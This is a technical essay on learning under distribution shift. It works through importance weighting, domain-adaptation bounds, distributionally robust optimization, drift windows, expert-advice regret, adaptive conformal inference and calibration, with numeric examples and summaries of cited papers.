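Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested importance weighting on census data. They trained models to predict incomes in other US states, first on data from California and then with more and more data from Puerto Rico added. For Washington state, the error rose as soon as they added the Puerto Rican data, and importance weighting did not prevent it. For Texas, a little of the new data helped, but more of it made both the weighted and the unweighted models worse.

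The two places differ in economy and cost of living, so people with the same job and education can have quite different incomes. Importance weighting gives a Puerto Rican engineer a high weight if Washington has many engineers, whether or not engineers there earn similar salaries. Jeong and Rothenhäusler instead gave all cases from the same place the same weight, choosing the weights so that the combined mix of occupations resembled the target state's. For Washington, this method gave Puerto Rico a weight close to zero, and the error stayed low.

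If the new place publishes only summaries, an analyst can still use entropy balancing to reweight the old cases to match them. Zhang and Rothenhäusler show that, under the random shift model, this reweighting is equivalent in large samples to moving the old predictor a full step towards the new data. They also show that a smaller step is usually better, because the summaries are noisy too.

For example, suppose an analyst wants to estimate a new mean from 10,000 old cases and the average of 1,000 new ones, and the shift adds a variance of 0.001σ² to the old average. The old average then has a total variance of 0.0011σ², and the new average has a variance of 0.001σ². The best estimate lies 0.0011/0.0021, or 52%, of the way from the old average to the new one. An analyst who assumed i.i.d. data would go only 9% of the way. Across Zhang and Rothenhäusler's datasets, adjusting how far to move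 in this way improved predictions more consistently than entropy balancing.

### A bound for two domains

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) consider a source domain with plenty of labeled cases and a target domain with only unlabeled ones, and they let P(Y|X) differ between the two. For example, a company might train a spam filter on existing users' email and then give it to a new user.

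Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error of a rule h in the source and target domains. Their bound for every rule in a class H is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Two rules in H may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the middle term is the largest such difference for any pair. If two spam filters disagree on 4% of the old email and 9% of the new, and no other pair has a larger difference, the term is 5 percentage points. The last term, λ, is ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where h* is the rule in H with the lowest total error across both domains.

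The proof has three steps:

1. If h is wrong about a target case, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two rules disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target domain.
2. That rate is at most ½·d(S, T) higher than in the source domain.
3. In the source domain, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

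The bound is the sum of these terms. If h is wrong on 8% of source cases, the middle term is 5 points, and h* is wrong on 4% of source cases and 6% of target cases, then h is wrong on at most 8 + 5 + (4 + 6) = 23% of target cases.

Unlabeled data are enough to estimate the middle term, because checking whether two rules disagree does not require knowing the correct labels. But a precise estimate takes a lot of data. For a class with a VC dimension of 10, at 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is about 20 percentage points with 100,000 unlabeled cases from each domain, and about 7 points with a million.

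We can't measure λ from unlabeled data, because it includes the target error of h*. Suppose the new user's email looks exactly like the old email, but this user wants everything that other people call spam and nothing else. The middle term is then zero, but any rule that is wrong on a share e of the old email is wrong on 1 − e of the new, so λ is 100% and the bound is useless. The unlabeled email would look the same if the new user agreed with everyone else and λ were close to zero.

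Some target labels would give an upper limit on λ, but they would also let the company measure the filter's target error directly. The bound is therefore most useful for showing that someone must already believe some single rule works well in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues make this assumption openly, and it is plausible for spam because most people agree on what spam is.

They also analyze how to use a small number of target labels. The learner minimizes α times the target error plus 1 − α times the source error. A larger α gives more weight to the target data, which is more relevant but scarce. The best value depends on the distance between the domains and the two sample sizes. In their experiments classifying reviews as positive or negative, intermediate values of α beat using only one domain or weighting every example equally.

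### Preparing for the worst distribution in a set

An analyst who cannot say what will change may still be able to limit how much. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts with a set U of distributions that might describe the new data and chooses the rule h with the lowest worst-case expected loss:

minimize over h: max { E_Q[loss of h] : Q in U }

The middle quantity is the upper prevision of the loss for the set U. Suppose rule A loses 0.1 on 90% of cases and 0.5 on the other 10%. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. Rule B loses more on the common cases and less on the rare ones.

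| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the common 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the rare 10% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average loss | 0.14 | 0.205 |
| Mean loss on the worst fifth | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Loss on the worst group | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Each of the last three rows gives the worst case over a different set U. For the average, U contains only the old distribution. For the mean of the worst fifth, U contains every distribution that makes no case more than five times as likely as before. Under rule A, the worst fifth consists of all the rare cases and an equal number of common ones, so its mean loss is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.30. For the last row, U contains every mix of the two groups, including one made up entirely of rare cases.

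Rule A is best without a shift, and rule B is best under either of the larger sets. If q is the share of rare cases in the new data, rule A's loss is 0.1 + 0.4q and rule B's is 0.2 + 0.05q. Rule B is therefore better only if the share rises from 10% to more than about 29%. If it rises to 20%, an analyst who prepared for the worst fifth, and so chose rule B, has a loss of 0.21, compared with 0.18 under rule A. Choosing a set therefore means forecasting how common the rare cases might become.

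### Choosing the size of the set

A common choice for U is every distribution within some distance r of the old one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Let D be the distance between the old and new distributions, and let L limit how quickly the loss can change as a case changes. Their upper bounds on the excess loss in the new data are, in simplified form:

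plain training: L · D + sampling terms

DRO: L · (distance from U to the new distribution) + penalty(r) + sampling terms

The distance from U to the new distribution is D − r until r reaches D, and zero after that. The penalty keeps growing with r, so a radius larger than the real shift only increases the penalty, while a smaller one leaves part of the shift uncovered. This trade-off is hard to see in most earlier theory, which lets r shrink to zero as data accumulate. Shrinking r this way protects against overfitting but not against a lasting shift. These results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that DRO beats plain training on any particular shift.

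Li and colleagues also study a method called robust satisficing, which needs no radius. The analyst sets an acceptable loss, and the method finds the rule whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distribution shifts further. In their analysis, DRO is the better choice when the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can be better when the analyst knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. They simulated a supplier that expects demand to rise by an uncertain amount. When early orders were cheap and the supplier greatly underestimated the rise, robust satisficing led to lower total costs. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive and disappeared when the supplier overestimated the rise.

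*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) compares different radii for training reward models, which score a language model's answers according to what people prefer. Performance on a standard benchmark improved as the radius increased to 0.2, then got worse. The developers could measure this because the benchmark had known answers, but a hospital choosing a radius for next year's patients can't test its choice on them in advance.

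### Slow drift and the best window

When data arrive one case at a time, it is natural to assume that the distribution changes only a little between cases. Suppose the true error of any candidate rule can change by at most Δ per case. A learner that trains on the latest r cases can't estimate the rules' errors precisely if r is small, but if r is large, some of the cases are so old that the rules' errors may have changed since.

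For rules with VC dimension d, the estimation error is roughly √(d/r). The oldest case in the window is about r steps old, so the drift error is at most rΔ. The total is

√(d/r) + rΔ

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = ½·√d · r^(−3/2), and therefore

best r = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3)

With d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, this is the cube root of 2.5 × 10¹⁰, or about 2,900 cases.

| Window | Estimation error | Drift error | Total |
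|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.317 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A clinic with 100 patients a day would train on about the last month. This window size is a rough estimate because the formula leaves out constants. For example, the average case in the window is half as old as the oldest one, so using rΔ/2 for the drift error would raise the best window to about 4,600 cases.

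The total error at the best window is 3·(dΔ/4)^(1/3). With i.i.d. data, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best rule by collecting more cases, but here a longer record does not help once it exceeds the best window. Reducing the error further requires slower drift or a simpler class of rules, and the drift must be eight times slower to halve the error. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, credit a 1998 paper with an algorithm that achieves an error of this order. They add that the rate is tight, meaning no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

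### Finding the window without knowing the drift

The formula requires Δ, which people rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does without it:

1. Start with the latest case and repeatedly consider doubling the window from r to 2r cases.
2. Calculate every candidate rule's error on the latest r cases and on the latest 2r cases, and find the largest difference between the two.
3. If the difference is small enough to be due to chance, double the window. Otherwise stop and train on the latest r cases.

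The algorithm checks only whether older cases look different enough from recent ones to make its estimate worse. It doesn't estimate the drift, which is often impossible with a single case from each distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, its error is within a constant factor of the best bound available to someone who knew how far the distribution had moved. If the distribution doesn't change, the algorithm uses at least half the record and loses almost no accuracy. The cases must still be independent, so the proof does not cover patients from the same outbreak.

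The constants in the proof set a very high threshold for stopping. Suppose a lender uses the algorithm to track a single default rate and accepts a 5% chance of failure. At a window of 4,096 loans, the algorithm would stop only if the default rates in the latest 4,096 and the latest 8,192 loans differed by at least about 26 percentage points. If the true rate had jumped from 5% to 15% 4,096 loans ago, the two figures would be about 15% and 10%, and the algorithm would continue, though an ordinary statistical test would easily detect the jump. A lender would therefore do better with a lower threshold, but the proof would no longer apply.

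*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) reduces this caution for data that fall into separate categories. Its algorithm estimates the sampling error from the data instead of assuming the worst case, which can give a tighter bound.

### Weighting past periods

A window gives every case in it full weight and every older case none. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* derives a more gradual weighting from the version of the random shift model in which the random weights W change over time. If a learner gives past period k a weight βₖ, with weights that add up to 1, its expected excess error is proportional to

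E[(W_next − Σ βₖWₖ)²] + Σ βₖ² · m/nₖ

Here m is the number of parts and nₖ is the number of cases in period k. The first term measures how much the next period differs from the weighted mixture of past periods. The second is sampling error, which is smallest when the learner spreads its weight over many cases.

Suppose a lender has two past years of equal size, and m is 1,000. The random weights have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 between consecutive years and 0.64 between years two apart. Minimizing the formula gives the following weights.

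| Loans per year | Weight on last year | Weight on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 70% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 10% |

The lender should weight both years almost equally if it has few loans, because sampling error then dominates, and rely mainly on the latest year if it has many. Under a different pattern of correlations, the best weights fall exponentially with the age of the data, a weighting scheme common in finance.

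In practice, nobody knows the correlations. An analyst can instead take past averages of many quantities, such as income and debt, and choose the weights that would have best predicted the averages in the following period. This assumes that the distribution keeps changing in the same pattern.

### Results on real shifts

The same paper tested its weighting on the Wild-Time yearbook portraits, with training data from before 1970 and test data from after. It took networks that Wild-Time's researchers had trained with various methods and refitted each network's final layer with weights on past years.

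| Training method | Accuracy as trained (%) | Accuracy after weighted refitting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.9 | 84.0 |
| Updating the network period by period | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| A-GEM, which updates without forgetting earlier periods | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| CORAL, which makes features from different periods look alike | 75.8 | 81.3 |
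| IRM, which looks for relations that hold in all periods | 78.0 | 80.2 |

The three methods designed for robustness scored 3 to 5 points lower than plain training. Results typically varied by 1 to 4 points across three training runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign that these methods helped. Weighted refitting helped in most cases, though some of that gain may come from refitting itself, since this comparison has no version refitted with equal weights. New labels helped much more on this task than any method that used only old ones. The best result with old labels was 84.9%, while Wild-Time's researchers got 94.6% by including later portraits in the training data.

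Across 15 stock indices, the method predicted how much prices fluctuate more accurately than equal weighting or using only the latest ten weeks, but it only tied with exponential weighting. The abstract's claim that the method outperforms standard weighting therefore doesn't hold for exponential weighting.

Results for DRO on tabular data are also discouraging. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) cites earlier evidence from Liu and colleagues that DRO and related methods often do poorly on real tables. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, using data with equal numbers of people at each level of education, and tested them on the original mix of education levels. Plain training classified 55% of all cases correctly, but only 8% in the worst group, and standard DRO also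 did very poorly. The paper's method, which allows for uncertainty about the distribution within each group, did better than both. But always predicting the lower income would be right for about three quarters of the people in this dataset, so plain training was an unusually weak baseline.

Robust methods still have a problem to solve, because standard models can be much less accurate on some groups than on average. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), XGBoost had a mean accuracy of 73% over five tabular benchmarks but 46% in the worst group. TabICL, a model pretrained on many tables, reached 74% and 48%. The better standard model therefore did little for the worst group, and a large increase in that group's share would make either model much less accurate overall.

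Regular retraining requires new outcomes but no theory of how the distribution shifts. Rahman and Tabassum compared four ways of maintaining an XGBoost credit model from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a cost of 1 to each recalibration and 5 to each retraining, in their own units.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 | 0 |
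| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 2.5 | 45 |
| Update only when tests detect drift | 0.641 | 3.2 | 12 |

Recalibration left the AUC unchanged because it hardly affects the ranking of borrowers. The selective policy retrained the model only once after its initial training and achieved about 60% of the improvement from yearly retraining. But Rahman and Tabassum chose the policy's thresholds using the same years on which they evaluated it, so a lender choosing them in advance would probably do worse.

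The unchanged model had learned only from loans issued before 2010, when there were probably far fewer of them, so some of the gain from retraining may come from having more data, not just newer data. The simulation also lets the lender use last year's outcomes immediately. Real borrowers can take years to repay or default, so a lender's newest complete data may already be several years old.

The delay can be shorter if developers train on the newest cases instead of setting them aside to choose between versions of a model, though the final test must still use later data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* examined this on the TabReD datasets, where the standard procedure trains on older cases and uses the most recent ones for validation. Choosing the validation cases at random let the models learn from the newest cases, which improved predictions on later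 data, mainly for methods that look up similar past cases. It also made results less stable. A split by time that kept the newest cases for training did about as well and gave more stable results.

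## Guarantees that hold for any sequence of data

Some guarantees hold however the data change, even if an opponent who knows the learner's method chooses every outcome, so they do not depend on whether a true distribution exists. They are also weaker. They can limit how much worse a learner does than the best of some chosen alternatives, or keep its rate of misses close to a target on average, but they can't ensure a low error on the next case.

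### Prediction with expert advice

Suppose a lender has 100 models for predicting default and doesn't know which to trust. Researchers call such models experts, however they work. In each round, the lender follows one expert's prediction, then sees the outcome and every expert's loss, which is between 0 and 1.

A standard method, known as Hedge, gives every expert a weight of 1 at the start. After each round it updates the weights by the rule

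new weight = old weight · exp(−η · loss)

where η is a learning rate. The lender picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. With η = 0.06, one mistake costs an expert about 6% of its weight.

Let L be the lender's expected total loss after T rounds and L* the total loss of the best of the N experts. The difference between them is the lender's regret. A theorem from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates, limits it for every possible sequence of losses:

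L − L* ≤ ln N / η + Tη / 8

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights:

1. The sum starts at N. After T rounds it is at least exp(−ηL*), because that is the best expert's own weight.
2. In a round where the lender's expected loss is ℓ, the sum shrinks to at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. This step uses a lemma from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality.
3. Multiplying over all rounds gives exp(−ηL*) ≤ N · exp(−ηL + Tη²/8). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound.

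The best learning rate is η = √(8 ln N / T), and the regret is then at most √(T ln N / 2). For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 152, or 0.015 per round. If the best model is wrong on 8% of loans, the lender should be wrong on at most about 9.5%. Even with a million experts, the average regret would be at most about 0.026.

### Poor experts and changing experts

Small regret guarantees accurate predictions only if at least one expert is accurate. Suppose the outcomes follow the doubling blocks of ones and zeros, and the only two experts are "always one" and "always zero". The better expert is wrong between a third and half of the time, and Hedge will do about as badly. If we add a third expert that always predicts a repeat of the previous outcome, that expert makes only 9 mistakes in the first 1,022 predictions. With three experts, the regret over those rounds is at most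 24, so Hedge makes at most 33 mistakes on average, an error rate of 3.2%.

The best expert can also change. Suppose one model is right on the first 5,000 of 10,000 loans and wrong on the rest, and another is the reverse. Each is wrong half the time, but a schedule that switches from the first to the second after 5,000 loans is never wrong. The lender can compete with such schedules by treating each one as an expert. There are many schedules, but the bound depends on their number only through its logarithm.

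| Switches allowed in 10,000 rounds | Largest average regret with 100 experts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.226 |

No computer could keep a separate weight for every schedule, but *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) describes practical methods whose regret is within a factor of about √(ln T) of the best achievable. As with bounded drift, faster change weakens the guarantee. With 100 switches, the lender's error rate could be about 23 percentage points higher than the best schedule's.

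### Adaptive conformal inference

Other methods predict a range instead of a single value and are designed to control how often the outcome falls outside it. Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and its error was at most 3 days for 900 of 999 earlier patients. If the next patient is exchangeable with these, a range of 3 days on either side of the prediction has at least a 90% chance of containing the true length of stay. This method is called conformal prediction, and its guarantee fails if, for example, an epidemic makes stays less predictable.

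Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the assumption of exchangeability with a simple correction after each outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, say 10%, and let α(t) be the rate that the method uses to set its range in round t. Let err(t) be 1 if the range misses the outcome and 0 otherwise. The update is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t))

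With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

The guarantee follows from the fact that α(t) can't move far. When it is below 0, the method predicts every possible value, so it can't miss and α(t) rises. When it is above 1, the method predicts an empty set, so it must miss and α(t) falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But α(t) also equals its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the differences α − err(t), so this sum has to stay small as well. The result is

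|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

For γ = 0.005, T = 10,000 and α(1) = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.905/50, or about 0.018. The miss rate over 10,000 rounds is therefore between 8.2% and 11.8%, whatever the data. After 1,000 rounds the margin is 18 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak for short records.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock market volatility, with a target miss rate of 10%. Over two-year periods, its coverage varied no more than chance would explain. A version with a fixed α(t) had long periods of poor coverage, such as for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They showed results for only four of the 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive version did well on all 12. They also tested both versions on county results from the 2020 US presidential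 election. The fixed version's coverage dropped whenever the count moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed near 90%. The order of the counties was partly artificial, since Gibbs and Candès sorted them by time zone and shuffled them within each zone.

Dividing the model's errors by the predicted volatility gave steady coverage, but using the raw errors made coverage vary much more. The theorem holds equally for both ways of measuring error, so it can't explain the good results over two-year periods.

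### What an average can hide

The long-run average can be right while the method fails for hundreds of cases in a row. Suppose hospital stays are unusually predictable for a while, and the range contains the true length of stay for 1,800 patients in a row. Over that time α(t) rises from 0.1 to 1, and the range shrinks to almost nothing. If an epidemic then starts and the range misses the true length of stay for the next 200 patients, α(t) falls back to 0.1, and the miss rate over all 2,000 patients is exactly 10%.

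Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a method can meet the target without using the data, by predicting every possible value in 90% of rounds and nothing in the other 10%. The update rule does nearly the same if γ is too large. With γ = 10, the guaranteed margin after 10,000 rounds shrinks to 0.0001, but nine out of every ten ranges contain either every possible value or none. The tighter bound is therefore not a reason to prefer a larger γ.

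Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, distinguish two measures of how far coverage is from its target. The first is the gap between average coverage and the target, and the second is the average size of the gap in each round. In the example from Bastani and colleagues, average coverage is exactly the 90% target, so the first measure is zero. But coverage is 100% in nine rounds out of ten, a gap of 10 points, and 0% in the tenth, a gap of 90 points, so the second measure is 18 points.

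The overall miss rate can also differ greatly from the miss rate within a group. If 90% of patients are younger and 10% are older, a method that misses 5% of the younger patients and 55% of the older ones has an overall miss rate of 10%.

Such failures can occur even when the data are i.i.d. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that a closely related method with a fixed step then has coverage of 0% and of 100% infinitely often, because chance eventually produces a run of hits or misses long enough to push the range to either extreme. The theorem does not give the frequency of these extremes, which may be very rare when the step is small.

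### Later versions

Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this problem by shrinking the step over time. The average miss rate still approaches the target for any sequence, and if the data are i.i.d. and the model is fixed, the range also settles at the right width. However, the range adjusts slowly to a late change because the steps are small by then. If the step shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.6), it is about 250 times smaller after 10,000 rounds than at the start. Their theorem still holds if an analyst resets the step after an apparent shift, as long as resets are not too frequent.

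*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) runs several versions of its method with different step sizes and chooses among them by exponential weighting, as Hedge does. After each round, it also spreads a small share of the total weight equally across all versions. A version with a large step size may do badly in stable periods, but this keeps its weight high enough that it can quickly gain most of the weight after an abrupt change.

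*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) aims for low regret over every interval of time. If the right width is 1 for the first half of the record and 100 for the second, a method should do well compared with the best width for each half, not only with the best single width for both. The regret here uses the pinball loss. With a 10% target, this loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the range falls short of the outcome and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too wide.

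Low regret does not guarantee coverage, though. Suppose a quantity rises by 0.01 every day for 1,000 days, and a method predicts each day that it will be no higher than yesterday. The method misses every time, but only by 0.01, so its average loss is 0.009. The best fixed limit has an average loss of about 0.45, so the method has negative regret and zero coverage. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, study a stricter kind of regret, which compares the method with the best alternative separately for each set of rounds in which the method used the same threshold. They show that, under mild conditions, a method has low regret of this kind if and only if its coverage is right at every threshold it uses. This rules out alternating between prediction sets that contain everything and sets that contain nothing.

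Bastani and colleagues' method guarantees coverage for each threshold and each group in a list, even if the groups overlap. The margin of error for each combination of threshold and group shrinks roughly as one over the square root of its number of cases, so with 100 patients it is about 10 percentage points or more. Ramalingam and colleagues extend Gibbs and Candès's update rule to groups by giving each group its own adjustable number, which reached the target coverage faster in their experiments. Both methods require a list of groups in advance.

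Liang and colleagues bound the average of the gaps directly, but they assume that the data are independent, with a distribution that may change. Their method estimates the range from past data and restarts when the miss rate has clearly changed. With N abrupt changes in T rounds, the average gap is at most on the order of √((N + 1)/T), up to logarithmic factors. The restart threshold in their proof is too cautious for most practical uses. For a range set around the 10,000th case, the method would need about 7,500 misses in a row to detect that coverage had fallen from 90% to zero.

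Most of these methods require each outcome to be known before the next prediction, and Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends long-run coverage to a related setting, where the learner receives only partial feedback.

### Calibrated forecasts without a distribution

In 1982, Philip Dawid proposed calibration as a basic test of probability forecasts, which requires, for example, that it rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. David Oakes then showed that no forecaster who follows a fixed rule can pass the test on every sequence. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) discusses his argument. In a simple version, an opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. The forecaster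 fails the test because it rains on all of the days with a forecast below 50% and on none of the others.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing forecasts at random. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to announce either a 45% or a 55% chance of rain. An opponent who must choose the weather before the toss can't make it rain only after the lower forecast. If it rains on half of all days, it rains on about half of the days with each forecast, so both forecasts are off by only about 5 percentage points. If it starts to rain more often, the forecaster can switch to higher forecasts.

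Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that such a strategy always exists:

1. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could announce each day's probability of rain, rounded to the nearest value on a grid. These forecasts would be calibrated apart from rounding and chance.
2. With a fixed number of days and a finite grid, forecasting becomes a finite game between two players with opposite interests.
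3. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if the forecaster can do well against each known strategy in such a game, then one random strategy does as well against all of them.

Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N. Reducing the expected error to 10 percentage points therefore takes at most 1,000 days, but reducing it to one point could take a million days, or more than 2,700 years. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) improves slightly on this rate of convergence.

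Calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that an uninformed forecaster can imitate an expert who knows the true process, if there is one. Calibrated forecasts can also be unhelpful, such as a constant forecast of 50% under the odd-and-even rule. Because a forecaster can be calibrated on any sequence, good calibration over many years does not show that the weather has a true distribution.

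### Betting in place of a true distribution

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a theory of probability on the idea that we can test forecasts by betting against them. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) describes the basic game, which has three players. Each day, Forecaster announces a probability of rain p. Skeptic then decides how many tickets s to buy at the price p, where each ticket pays 1 krone if it rains, and a negative s means selling tickets. Finally, Reality decides whether it rains (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and Skeptic's capital changes by

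s · (y − p)

Forecaster does well if Skeptic can't get rich without risking bankruptcy. Suppose Forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, but it rains on 600 of 1,000 days. If Skeptic always bets a fifth of the current capital on rain, a rainy day multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a dry day by 0.8. One krone becomes 1.2⁶⁰⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰⁰, or about 560 million kroner, whatever the order of the rainy and dry days. If it rains on only 500 days, Skeptic loses almost everything but never goes into debt.

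In ordinary probability theory, the strong law of large numbers is that the average difference between outcomes and their probabilities approaches zero with probability one. In the betting version, Skeptic has a strategy that never risks bankruptcy and makes Skeptic infinitely rich if the average difference does not approach zero. This result requires only the forecasts that Forecaster actually makes, not a probability for the whole sequence. The frequency of rain doesn't have to settle, because the forecasts can change from day to day.

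The betting approach loses very little compared with the usual theory of probability. *Prequential probability* (2009) proves that, for forecasts of events with two outcomes, an event has probability zero in the betting sense if and only if it has probability zero in the usual sense. Ordinary tests of forecasts are therefore justified in both theories.

Betting strategies can also produce forecasts. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk and Shafer consider a Skeptic who reveals in advance how many tickets s(p) they would buy at each price p, where s(p) changes continuously with p. If s(p) is zero at some price, Forecaster announces that price. If Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster announces 100%, so a ticket costs as much as it can pay. If Skeptic would sell at every price, Forecaster announces 0%. In all three cases, Skeptic's capital does not grow, whatever Reality does.

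This needs no randomness because a bettor could exploit the opponent in Oakes's problem only by switching abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50%, and a continuous strategy can't do that. But it protects Forecaster only against the chosen strategy. Another Skeptic with better information about the weather might still get rich.

### When learning is possible at all

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asks which sequences of inputs would let a learner's average loss approach zero for any fixed relation between inputs and outcomes. He assumes that the loss is bounded and that each outcome is an exact function of its input, Y = f(X). The inputs can shift in any way, but f can't change, so his results cover changes in P(X) but not in P(Y|X).

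His condition concerns sets of inputs A₁, A₂, A₃, … in which each set contains the next and no input belongs to all of them. For every such sequence of sets, it requires

E[ lim sup (1/n) · (number of the first n inputs that fall in A_k) ] → 0 as k grows

The limit superior, taken as n grows, is the upper probability from the theory of unstable frequencies. The condition requires that as regions shrink to nothing, the long-run share of the data that falls in them also shrinks to zero. It fails if the inputs are 1, 2, 3, and so on. Let A_k contain all numbers from k upwards. No number is in all of these sets, but for every k, all but the first k − 1 inputs fall in A_k, so the share of inputs in A_k approaches 1. Every input is new, and earlier outcomes give no information about the next one.

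The condition holds whenever the relative frequency of every set of inputs has a limit. A theorem from measure theory implies that the expected limits then form an ordinary probability distribution, under which the probability of sets that shrink to nothing approaches zero. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … does not contradict this. Each number has a limiting frequency of zero, but some sets of numbers, such as the set of all positions of ones in the doubling blocks, have no limiting frequency.

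But the condition can hold even when relative frequencies do not converge. In Hanneke's example, two inputs alternate in blocks, each three times as long as the last, so their frequencies keep swinging between about 1/4 and 3/4. The condition still holds because any sequence of sets that shrinks to the empty set eventually excludes both inputs. Each input always has the same outcome, so a learner only has to see it once.

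Hanneke compares three kinds of learner. A fixed learner trains on the first n cases and then never changes its rule. A self-adaptive learner gets no more outcomes after training but keeps adjusting its rule to the new inputs. An online learner sees every outcome after predicting it.

| Inputs | Do all frequencies converge? | Fixed or self-adaptive learner | Online learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | Yes | Can succeed | Can succeed |
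| Two inputs in alternating blocks that triple in length | No | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| A new input for each block, with blocks that double in length | No | Cannot succeed for every f | Can succeed |
| A new input every time | No | Cannot succeed for every f | Cannot succeed for every f |

Fixed and self-adaptive learners can both succeed on exactly the processes that meet Hanneke's condition. One self-adaptive method works for all of these processes, but no single fixed method does if the inputs can take a continuous range of values, so a fixed method would have to be chosen to suit the process. Hanneke points out that very few common methods use new inputs to adjust their rule, although this is often easy because it requires no new outcomes.

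Online learners can succeed on more processes than fixed learners, which never see the outcomes for later inputs. In the third row of the table, an online learner makes at most one mistake per block, and blocks become ever rarer. Hanneke left open exactly when online learning is possible, and *Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) settled the question. Online learning is possible if, for every way of dividing the inputs into a sequence of separate regions, the number of regions visited grows more slowly than the number of cases. One method works for all such processes. It predicts the outcome of the most similar past case, but deletes a past case after using it twice. Without this limit, a few misleading cases could cause an unlimited number of mistakes.

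These results depend on the loss being bounded. In *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022) prove that when the loss from a single mistake can be arbitrarily large, learning is possible only if the data contain finitely many distinct inputs, in which case memorizing them is enough.

The theorems also give no rate at which a learner's average loss approaches zero. It may get close only after more cases than any hospital will ever treat, whereas the bound for expert advice applies after any chosen number of rounds. An analyst also has no sure way to check the theorems' condition from data. Hanneke proves that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test is guaranteed to eventually give the right answer about whether a process allows learning. This holds for all three kinds of learner.
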